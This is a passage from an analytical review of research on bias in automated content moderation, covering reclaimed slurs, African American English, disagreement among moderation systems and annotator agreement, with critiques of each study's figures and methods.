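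ShieldGemma scores a text against a written policy, so Chance and Chang tested it differently, by adding a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. A platform would naturally try this first. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which looks like a success.

Changing the policy lowered ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.13 changes the label only if the post had scored between 0.50 and 0.63. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts, and most of the posts were reclaimed, so lower scores produced more correct labels. Raising the threshold would probably have had some of the same effect without changing the policy.

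The drop was still twice as large for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, which might suggest that ShieldGemma applied the exception as intended to some extent. But the difference varied by slur. For the n-word, scores fell by nearly the same amount for reclaimed posts (0.15) and derogatory ones (0.13). For the b-word, they fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The pooled figures imply that the gap in favor of reclaimed posts was wider for the f-word. A platform that adopted this exception would remove fewer reclaimed posts but also miss more abuse.

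Adding definitions of the eight contexts to the prompt also had mixed effects. Gemma 2 identified the context correctly 25% of the time with the basic prompt and 41% with the longer one. WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it put nearly everything into three categories.

Chance and Chang conclude that systems are correctable only if their policy is in the prompt. They treat Llama Guard 3 as a system that can't be steered, which is doubtful because Meta trained the original Llama Guard to follow the categories in its prompt. Chance and Chang could have tried adding an exception to Llama Guard 3's hate category, as they did with ShieldGemma's policy.

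### Explanations that repeat the definitions

The longer prompt changed the models' explanations more consistently than their labels. Chance and Chang compared the most characteristic words in explanations of each verdict. With the basic prompt, the models mentioned emoji, hashtags, affection and power. With the longer prompt, they used words from the definitions, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "low opinion". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of "derogatory" verdicts on the n-word.

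Chance and Chang take this to mean that the models repeat the definitions to support whichever verdict they give. They may be right, but word counts are poor evidence for it. A careful human moderator would also use the same words for opposite verdicts, writing that one post expresses pride and another doesn't. The paper notes that "positive" scored highly in explanations of derogatory verdicts because it appeared in statements that positive intent was absent. The labels are more informative, and they show that supplying a definition didn't reliably help the models apply it.

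### Stating who wrote the post

An earlier experiment tested the effect of the author's identity separately from other help. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users that contained slurs and that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic. They then inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs into the templates. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each text was harmful, once assuming an in-group author and once assuming an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by an in-group author and 82.4% if written by an outsider.

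The researchers gave three models, all now old, the same definition of harm as the annotators. The basic prompt added nothing about the author. A second prompt stated whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post. A third also included four solved examples with explanations. The table gives the F1 for finding harmful texts when the author was supposed to be in-group:

| Model | Basic prompt | Author stated | Author stated, with examples |
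|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Stating the author's identity helped GPT-3.5 a little and the other two hardly at all. Giving examples helped two of the three models. Even in the best case, Llama 2 with examples, six out of ten flagged texts were harmless.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 caught many more harmful texts when they were told that an outsider had written the post, and GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.81. So the models could connect a slur with its author's identity, but they used that connection more readily to classify a post as harmful than to classify it as harmless.

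The models' harm scores also depended heavily on which slur a text contained. With the basic prompt, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators' labels. This dependence weakened as the prompts provided more context.

Dorn and colleagues claim that the models did worst on texts whose wording made in-group authorship clear, such as "some of us" after a slur. On these 464 texts, no model had an F1 above 0.24 with any prompt. The scores are low mostly because few of the texts were harmful, which keeps precision very low. The published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so only about 15 of the texts were harmful.

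The false positive rates, however, show that clear signs of an in-group author did make GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more lenient. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the harmless texts in the full set and about 60% of those with such signs. Llama 2's rate was also lower on the second group, but both models still flagged far too many harmless texts.

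### Author biographies and newer models

All the audited models with well-known release dates came out in 2024 or earlier. Newer models still wrongly flag reclaimed slurs. In Wang and Song's September 2026 test, most of GLM-5.3-Flash's false flags on sentences about Black people were on reclaimed slurs. But the best models of late 2026 haven't had a comparable audit.

A competition in early 2026 offers some evidence on a slightly newer model and a more realistic kind of context. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 teams that built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. Most teams fine-tuned small classifiers, but the best English system prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 with information about reclaimed terms. Its average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other posts was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a fine-tuned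 baseline.

For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the author's profile biography, which a platform is much more likely to have than a reliable statement of someone's identity. Adding the biography lowered the score in more than half of the comparisons, and the largest gain was about 0.03. For the team that used Claude, the score rose by 0.01 in Italian and fell by 0.01 in Spanish. Some teams blamed the poor results on uninformative biographies such as "Music lover".

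Scores were much higher in Italian, where the best system reached 0.90. Annotators also agreed more in Italian, with an alpha of 0.60 compared with 0.16 in English. Clearer labels probably account for some of the difference. Vocabulary also helped, because some Italian slurs and spellings appeared only in reclaimed posts, and a classifier could label those posts correctly just by recognizing the word.

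Platforms could try to infer a user's identity from more than their biography, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. Chance and Chang would rather send posts that may contain reclaimed slurs to human reviewers and involve the communities in writing policy. Human review would avoid automatically removing every reclaimed slur, but the low agreement in IYKYK suggests the outcome would often depend on which community member reviewed the post.

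A better policy prompt might ask whether the post disparages someone and avoid the word "reclaimed". For all three slurs, the IYKYK annotators agreed more on whether a use was derogatory than on whether it was reclaimed. But their alphas for derogatory use were still only 0.19 to 0.33, so a policy based on that question would leave many posts in dispute.

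## African American English: matched sentences and inherited labels

An author's grammar and everyday vocabulary can also lead moderators to misjudge posts that contain no slurs. Most research on this problem compares African American English (AAE) with Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example from Perspective. The tool scored the toxicity of "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

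### Human labels and the classifiers trained on them

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in the training labels. They studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for toxicity, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A statistical model estimated how likely each tweet was to be AAE, based on its words. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

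The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. They compared its errors on AAE tweets with its errors on tweets in "White-aligned" English, meaning tweets whose words are typical of white users:

| Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly labeled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly labeled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labeled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
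| Larger collection: wrongly labeled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers were too strict with AAE and too lenient with White-aligned English. Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because the first classifier labeled 94.3% of the AAE tweets correctly but only 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. Its accuracy on AAE was high even though it mislabeled nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets, because the data contained few of them. At most about one AAE tweet in eight can have lacked the label "offensive" (0.057 / 0.463 ≈ 0.12).

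The collection method probably explains the shortage, since the dataset's builders started from a list of 1,000 hate speech terms. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even when every label is correct. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier put AAE tweets in classes such as hate speech or harassment more often than SAE tweets. The gap usually shrank but didn't disappear when they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, so offensive keywords explain only part of it.

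To test whether the labels themselves were at fault, Sap and colleagues had three groups of new crowdworkers rate a sample of 1,351 tweets. The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect-priming group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. The race-priming group had instructions that encouraged them to think about the author's likely race. In the control group, 42.5% of the ratings of AAE tweets were that the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% with dialect priming and 30.1% with race priming.

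A lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the experiment does show that the labels depend a good deal on the annotator's guess about the speaker. Annotators' own views matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 follow-up by Sap's group in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

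*Demoting Racial Bias* used adversarial training, which penalizes a classifier when a tweet's dialect can be inferred from the classifier's internal representation of it. This cut the false positive rate on AAE by 2.2 to 3.2 percent without making the classifier less useful, a small gain given that the paper cites a rate of up to 46% as the problem to solve.

### The same message in two varieties

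A prompted moderator doesn't learn its task from one set of crowdworkers' labels, so it may not have the same bias. The broadest test so far is Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg ran 19 general-purpose models from nine organizations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

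For the toxicity test, Törnberg wrote 20 short confrontational or frustrated messages in SAE, then converted each to AAE by applying a fixed list of nine features wherever the grammar allowed. The list includes dropping "is" or "are", using "be" for recurring states, multiple negation, "ain't", "gon'" for the future, and "-in'" for "-ing". Applying three of these features to "She isn't doing anything" gives "She ain't doin' nothing." The conversion was meant to keep the content the same. The models received the messages in batches of ten, drawn at random from both varieties and without dialect labels, and answered yes or no for each.

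Eighteen of the 19 models called the AAE messages toxic more often than their matched counterparts. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points. The gap for anger was larger, at 15.3 points, and appeared in all 19 models. A separate set of 15 pairs of short self-introductions produced much bigger differences. The share of texts the models judged to have a "professional tone" was 77.4 points lower in AAE, and the share whose author they judged to be educated was 68.8 points lower.

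The toxicity gap is large enough to matter on a platform, but the count of 18 out of 19 makes it look more certain than it is. Every model judged the same 20 pairs. If a few of the AAE versions were slightly harsher than their originals, that could have affected every model's results, and adding more models wouldn't reveal the mistake. The messages were also confrontational, so many were probably close to the border between rude and toxic, where a small shift can change the verdict. The gap is likely to be smaller in ordinary conversation. Because nobody labeled which messages were actually toxic, the 0.091 difference in flagging rates can't be read as a difference in false positive rates.

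The batches may also have widened the gap. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 real AAE tweets, each paired with an SAE version written by a crowdworker. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including rudeness, politeness and aggression. One condition presented each tweet alone, and the other presented both versions together.

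The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated each tweet alone, they favored SAE on all twelve traits, but often only slightly. The largest gaps were on traits such as articulation, where d was between 0.59 and 0.69. When the two versions appeared together, most of the gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's rose by an average of 52%, but some Llama models didn't consistently show an increase.

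Törnberg's batches mixed the two varieties, so a model could compare them, though the two versions of one message were rarely next to each other. The gap might therefore be smaller than 0.091 on a platform that judges each post in a separate call, and larger on one that puts many posts into a single prompt to save money. Neither paper tested this for toxicity, but it would be easy to check.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score the model had originally given the SAE version. When the tweets appeared alone, the gap narrowed for traits such as laziness and incoherence but widened for rudeness and aggression, the traits most relevant to moderation. Instructing the model to be fair reduced bias in most cases, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

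### Names, stated identity and dialect

A moderator can infer an author's race from dialect, a name or an explicit statement, and these cues have different effects. In a separate experiment, Törnberg inserted first names into 211 short, bland self-descriptions, such as one about enjoying quiet moments at home. The names came from voter records, and each was distinctive of one of five ethnic groups. Each version with a minority name had a matching version with a white name. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person described.

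Names had much smaller effects than dialect. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 0.012 and was statistically significant in only one model. The largest penalty for Black names was 0.060, on self-discipline. In the name experiment, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 0.031 on average, but in the dialect experiment they rated people who wrote introductions in AAE as less hireable, by 0.305.

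Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discriminating by name, because auditors often check for it, and have paid less attention to dialect. That would explain the reversal, though the experiment can't confirm it. Dialect also changes nearly every sentence and can make a text sound less formal, whereas a name only hints at identity. Some of the penalty for AAE on "professional tone" may be a penalty for informality, which an informal SAE version would also have received. The names experiment had no question about toxicity, so it doesn't show whether hiding usernames from a moderator would help.

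Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, compared stated identity with dialect in hate speech detection itself. They started with 3,000 sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, 600 of them hateful. In one version, they put a phrase such as "The African-American person said" before the sentence. In the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in the dialect of the group. They did this for five groups and counted how often the verdict changed from the one on the original sentence:

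| Model | Speaker called African-American | Rewritten in AAE | Rewritten in British English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are more robust. This is true for both dialect and stated identity, but the improvement was far greater for stated identity. From the smaller Llama to the larger one, the share of changed verdicts fell by 85% when the prompt named the speaker's group and by 30% when the sentence was in AAE. All four models are now old. A revised version of the study, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested three large models and one smaller one and reached the same conclusions about size and dialect.

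These percentages measure instability, not bias against a group, because they count changes in both directions. Many verdicts changed from "hateful" to "not hateful", and in three of the four models British English changed more verdicts than AAE did. The evidence of bias is that, among sentences a model had originally labelled "not hateful", the African-American and Jamaican versions were more likely than the others to become "hateful".

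Stated identity and dialect also affect how a model treats its own users. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia. Sometimes the user's message began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and sometimes the instruction was in AAE instead. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, was an estimated 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. Nearly all of this penalty disappeared with the AAE instruction.

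Haq and Saldías call the effect of dialect a "jailbreak", meaning that it gets past the model's safety training, but their counts don't support this for AAE. Nearly 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were refusals. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts per condition, Gemma evaded 630 when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 when it was in plain SAE with no personal details. So AAE produced slightly more evasions than SAE. The personal details caused most of the failures, and caused more when they included the word "Black". The experiment suggests that mentioning race in a prompt can change a model's behavior in ways that dialect alone doesn't, though it involved no moderation verdicts.

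### Labels from language models

Companies and researchers also use general models to label training data for smaller classifiers, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran the classifiers on tweets in AAE and SAE. The classifiers put AAE tweets in classes such as "hate", "offensive" and "abuse" at a higher rate than SAE tweets, and their false positive rate was also higher on AAE. Replacing crowdworkers with a language model did not remove the problem that Sap and colleagues found.

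Some of this bias could come from the choice of tweets, as in the older datasets, and not from the labels. But when Okpala and Cheng added dialect priming to the labeling prompts, the classifiers put even more AAE tweets in the negative classes. Priming changes the labels but not the tweets, so the labels must account for at least that increase.

The result is surprising because priming had the opposite effect on people. *Offensive Content Detection in Online Social Platforms* (Okpala, 2024), the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, describes priming as a possible way to reduce bias. Several explanations could account for why it failed, and no experiment has shown which is correct.

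Sap and colleagues compared ratings of AAE tweets, while Okpala and Cheng looked at classifiers trained on the new labels. If a longer prompt that discusses dialect makes a model label all tweets more strictly, classifiers trained on its labels will flag more AAE tweets even if the prompt adds no bias against AAE in particular. Ruling this out would require checking whether flags on SAE tweets rose by the same amount.

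People and models may also use the information differently. A crowdworker who learns that a tweet is in AAE can recall hearing similar phrases used in a friendly way, and may worry about looking racist. Naming the dialect could instead lead a model to draw on stereotypes associated with it in the training data. The evidence for this is mixed. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the two versions of a tweet appeared side by side. But when tweets appeared alone, which is closer to normal dataset labeling, it reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, summarized by Haq and Saldías, found that models described African Americans more positively when the prompt mentioned race than when it only contained their dialect.

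A third explanation, probably the best, is that models treat information about identity as grounds for flagging a post. This would fit Dorn and colleagues' experiment on reclaimed slurs, in which two of the models used an author's identity more readily to flag a post than to clear it. Mentioning African Americans in a prompt about hate speech may likewise make race seem relevant to the verdict without indicating that the grammar is harmless. One could test this by attaching the label "AAE" to SAE tweets. If false flags rose there too, the label itself would be the cause.

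The cause of this bias in general models is less clear. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. But AAE is rare in that data. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Deas and colleagues which found that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that automated filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. If that is right, the mistakes of older toxicity classifiers reduced how much AAE newer models could learn from. Reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, also tend to give SAE higher scores.

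### Whether the two versions match

Comparisons of matched texts are valid only if the AAE resembles what people actually write and both versions mean the same thing. The rewrites by Llama 3 8B in *Who Speaks Matters* often seem to fail both conditions. The model turned "I would put it back in after the procedure" into a caricature with spellings such as "fo sho" and "dat", and added a complaint, "Ah ain't got time fo' no mess". It then classified its own version as hateful. In another example, it rewrote a hateful sentence about wanting to shoot children as a suggestion in mock British English that a "bashing" would sort them out. The verdict changed to "not hateful", but the threat had also become milder.

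Malik and colleagues, who are native speakers of the dialects, checked random samples and judged that the rewrites kept the original meaning. They also found that 372 of the 15,000 rewrites were refusals, in which Llama had returned something like an apology. An apology isn't hateful, so it would count as a changed verdict whenever the original sentence was hateful. If the refusals stayed in the test set and mostly replaced hateful sentences, they could account for about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's changed verdicts.

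Törnberg's fixed list of features avoids invented content but can alter the meaning. In AAE, "he be late" means he is usually late, so it is a fair match for "he's always late" but a harsher accusation than "he's late". Adding "real" before an adjective makes an insult stronger unless the SAE version already had a word like "very". Törnberg says the content was identical but describes no check by AAE speakers. Applying every feature wherever the grammar permits may also produce denser dialect than most people use online. Haq and Saldías used a single AAE instruction, which they warn may not represent natural speech. It contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", which looks like a typing error.

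Kondapally and colleagues worked in the other direction, from real AAE tweets to SAE versions written by people. This makes the AAE authentic, but they favored tweets that a dialect model had identified with 99.9% confidence, so the sample leaves out people who use only a few features of AAE. A crowdworker who doesn't know the dialect well may also misread a joke, or change the tweet's tone along with its grammar. Real tweets without a matched version, like those in the first studies, avoid these problems, but the AAE and SAE tweets may be about different things.

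Artificial dialect can help researchers find a problem but is less reliable for measuring it. FuzzE, a tool that estimates a classifier's bias against AAE from a dataset containing only SAE, produced estimates that correlated only moderately with those from real AAE text. A better test of moderators would have AAE speakers write each message in both AAE and SAE, and have other AAE speakers, who haven't seen the pairs, rate how hostile each version is. Researchers could then drop the pairs that differ in hostility before testing any model.

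## Seven moderation systems given the same sentences

Two platforms with the same rules may treat the same post differently if they use different moderation systems. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems to measure how much their results differed. Four were prompted moderators, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which return scores for fixed categories such as hate, and the seventh was Perspective.

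The seven systems gave the same sentences widely different scores, especially for insults to groups that hate speech policies don't usually protect. But the experiment can't show which system was right, and some of the differences come from how each system's score is defined.

### Building the sentences

Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase such as "are animals" or "don't fit in here". It could end there or continue with one of 70 incitements. Of these, 25 were weak ("and we can't let them continue unchecked"), 25 were strong ("and they need to be wiped out") and 20 were specific calls to action ("Let's burn their building down"). Fasching and Lelkes used every combination. They give the number of hostile phrases as 55, but their total fits 54:

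2 quantifiers × 125 groups × 54 phrases × 71 endings = 958,500

Every group therefore appears in the same 7,668 sentences. The groups range from races and religions to Ivy League students and anti-vaxxers, and some of the group names are slurs. The same phrase can still mean different things when applied to different groups. "Need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense when said of Boomers.

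Another 378,750 sentences served as controls, 318,750 of them positive ("are great people") and 60,000 neutral ("are okay").

The four general models received a short prompt that asked them to say whether the text needed flagging and to rate it from 1 to 10, without defining hate speech. In a preliminary test, rewording the prompt hardly changed any model's answers, so the choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the differences between models.

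### Averages on different scales

On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. GPT-4o averaged 0.569, Mistral Large averaged 0.797, and the other three systems fell between 0.583 and 0.714. Fasching and Lelkes call GPT-4o and Perspective the "most measured", but they wrote all of these sentences to be hateful, so a low score could just as well be a mistake.

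The averages also mix different quantities. Perspective estimates toxicity, which is not the same as hate speech. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It doesn't measure severity, as Hartmann and colleagues point out in their paper on Perspective's closure.

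The general models rated severity. The published spreads for three of them are multiples of one ninth, which implies that Fasching and Lelkes rescaled ratings from 1–10 to 0–1. GPT-4o's 0.569 would then be an average rating of about 6. A rating of 5, which the prompt described as moderate hate speech, would become 0.44. A model that was certain a sentence was moderately hateful would therefore give it a lower score than an endpoint that was only fairly sure it was hateful at all.

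Even the two endpoints aren't directly comparable. Judging by which texts they flagged, Mistral's threshold is a score of 0.629 and OpenAI's is about 0.40.

Some of the sentences call a group too sensitive and others call for its extermination, so a moderation system should score them differently. But Fasching and Lelkes also treat a wide spread of scores as a sign of inconsistency. The middle half of the scores covered a range of 0.747 for OpenAI's endpoint and only 0.014 for Mistral's. A system that gives all the sentences nearly the same score is consistent only because it doesn't distinguish mild statements from extreme ones.

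### Groups that divide the systems

Scores varied most for groups defined by interest, education or class:

| Type of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a score between 0 and 1 can vary less when its average, m, is close to 1. Its standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 for interest groups and 0.38 for sexual orientation. The observed standard deviations are 62% and 51% of these limits, so a difference remains, but it is smaller than the difference between the raw standard deviations.

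These deviations also seem to combine disagreement between systems with variation between sentences. The same is probably true of the standard deviations above 0.2 reported for 98 of the 125 groups. "Woke people" is one of the paper's examples of dramatic disagreement, but the seven systems' averages for that group have a standard deviation of only about 0.18.

Comparing two groups within each system avoids the problem of different scales. The paper gives both of these averages for six systems:

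| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

All six systems gave higher scores to attacks on Christians than to attacks on "woke" people, but the gap was 0.40 for OpenAI's endpoint and at most 0.12 for the others. This is good evidence that the choice of system affects which groups get protection, but not that OpenAI's endpoint was wrong. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as an attack based on protected characteristics such as race or gender, and being "woke" isn't usually one of those. The general models were given no policy prompt, so which groups counted depended on each model's defaults.

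A shared policy doesn't remove the disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.5, on the written policy of the social network Bluesky. Qwen often passed posts that Gemma labeled rude. Gemma labeled one post "intolerance" for its hostility to Christians, while Qwen labeled it "rude" for its crude language. Both labels have some basis in the policy, so more rules might not settle such a case unless the policy also said which rule takes priority.

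### Praise, with and without slurs

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint averaged above 0.1 even for praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers. These are average scores, although Fasching and Lelkes call them false positive rates. A system with an average of 0.1 could have flagged about a tenth of the sentences or none of them.

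It is also debatable whether some of the highest scores are errors. Mistral's endpoint gave more than 0.99 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 and 0.02. Many people would want a platform to remove "All KKK members are great people", though it insults nobody directly. Perspective's score of 0.596 for praise of "stupid people" is easier to understand, because the group's name is itself an insult.

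The systems disagreed more when a group was named with a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". Claude scored such sentences 0.855 to 0.998 when the slurs were for Black people, and Mistral's endpoint was similarly strict. OpenAI's endpoint scored them 0.018 to 0.142. The slur apparently determined Claude's and Mistral's scores, while the praise had more effect on OpenAI's.

Either approach can fail, because the template doesn't show whether the slur is reclaimed or meant to mock. OpenAI's low scores also don't show that its endpoint handles reclaimed slurs well, since real posts containing them often scored high in Chance and Chang's audit.

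### Checking the systems against human labels

Finding out which system is wrong requires texts that people have labeled. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024, including Perspective and an earlier OpenAI endpoint. On 50,000 news comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, the error rates were:

| Service | False positive rate | False negative rate |
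|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Some of the disagreement among the systems comes from differences in quality. Amazon's service made fewer errors of both kinds than OpenAI's or Microsoft's. Google's service and Perspective made opposite trade-offs, with Google's flagging most harmless comments and Perspective missing a fifth of the toxic ones. Perspective may have had an advantage, because toxicity benchmarks usually use the same annotation scheme as its training data.

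Thresholds explain part of the trade-off. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. But a randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts.

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though only half were hateful. Its scores separated hateful texts from harmless ones no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

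### Equally accurate models that disagree

Moderation systems with nearly the same average accuracy can still disagree about individual texts. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. For example, if two models are each wrong about 10 texts out of 100, but not the same 10, they give different verdicts on up to 20.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured arbitrariness in small classifiers. They fine-tuned the same language model on ToxiGen 40 times, changing only the random seed. The seed set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading public classifier and ran them on four hate speech datasets.

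At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34% of the texts. One dissenting version is enough for a text to count, so this figure tends to rise as researchers add versions. A platform deploys only one version, so the more relevant figure is the 8.3% chance that two randomly chosen versions disagree. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases.

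The two figures together show how lopsided the votes were. If k of M models flag a text, the share of pairs that disagree is:

2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

Among texts with any disagreement, the average share was about 24% (0.083/0.342), which corresponds to a split of roughly 5 to 30 among the 35 models. Coin flips would usually produce a much closer split. Still, one text in twelve is a lot for the verdict to depend on a random seed, and users have no way of knowing that it does.

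The disagreements didn't affect all groups equally. At least two versions disagreed on 35% of the texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of those attacking women or men. In a second set of 16 models trained on Jigsaw's data, the disagreement rate for racist texts was more than twice the rate for sexist ones. Gomez and colleagues call this discrimination. The texts about some groups may also have been harder to classify, which would matter legally but make little difference to the people affected.

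Stronger models may have less of this problem. The public classifier was only 58% accurate on one of the four datasets, and a model that is often unsure can easily change its verdict after retraining. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that larger, more accurate models disagreed less. Fasching and Lelkes's seven systems aren't a strict example of predictive multiplicity, because nobody has shown that they are equally accurate. They also differ in much more than their random seeds.

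### Whether people disagree less

Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) found that small models agreed with each other less than people did. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* compared three such models with three human annotators per post on 39,148 English and Spanish posts. The average kappa between two people was 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the dataset, while between two models it was 0.17 to 0.24.

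The models were compressed and had no definition of hate speech, whereas annotators usually work from guidelines. Some models also flagged posts much more readily than others. On the HateXplain dataset, Mistral Nemo wrongly flagged 7,175 posts and Llama 3.1 8B only 691. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Llama's false flags and its 2,794 misses would give a kappa of about 0.54 with the human majority if they covered the full dataset, but the reported kappa is 0.03. The models probably did disagree more than the people did, but how much more is uncertain.

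Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, seem to find the opposite. Using 135,556 labels from 8,472 people, they compared how annotators with and without a given trait labeled posts attacking a given group. Labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 comparisons (46%). Older annotators, for example, tended to see more hate than younger ones. The researchers then had a model called Solar label the same posts while playing each annotator, with the same age, race, religion and so on. Only 65 comparisons (3.3%) showed a significant difference.

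The low figure mostly shows that the role made little difference. It doesn't mean Solar is less biased than people, because the method compares Solar with itself in different roles and can't detect a bias that Solar has in every role. Where people and Solar both showed a significant difference, the direction and strength were unrelated (correlation −0.1), so asking a model to play a diverse panel is a poor substitute for recruiting one.

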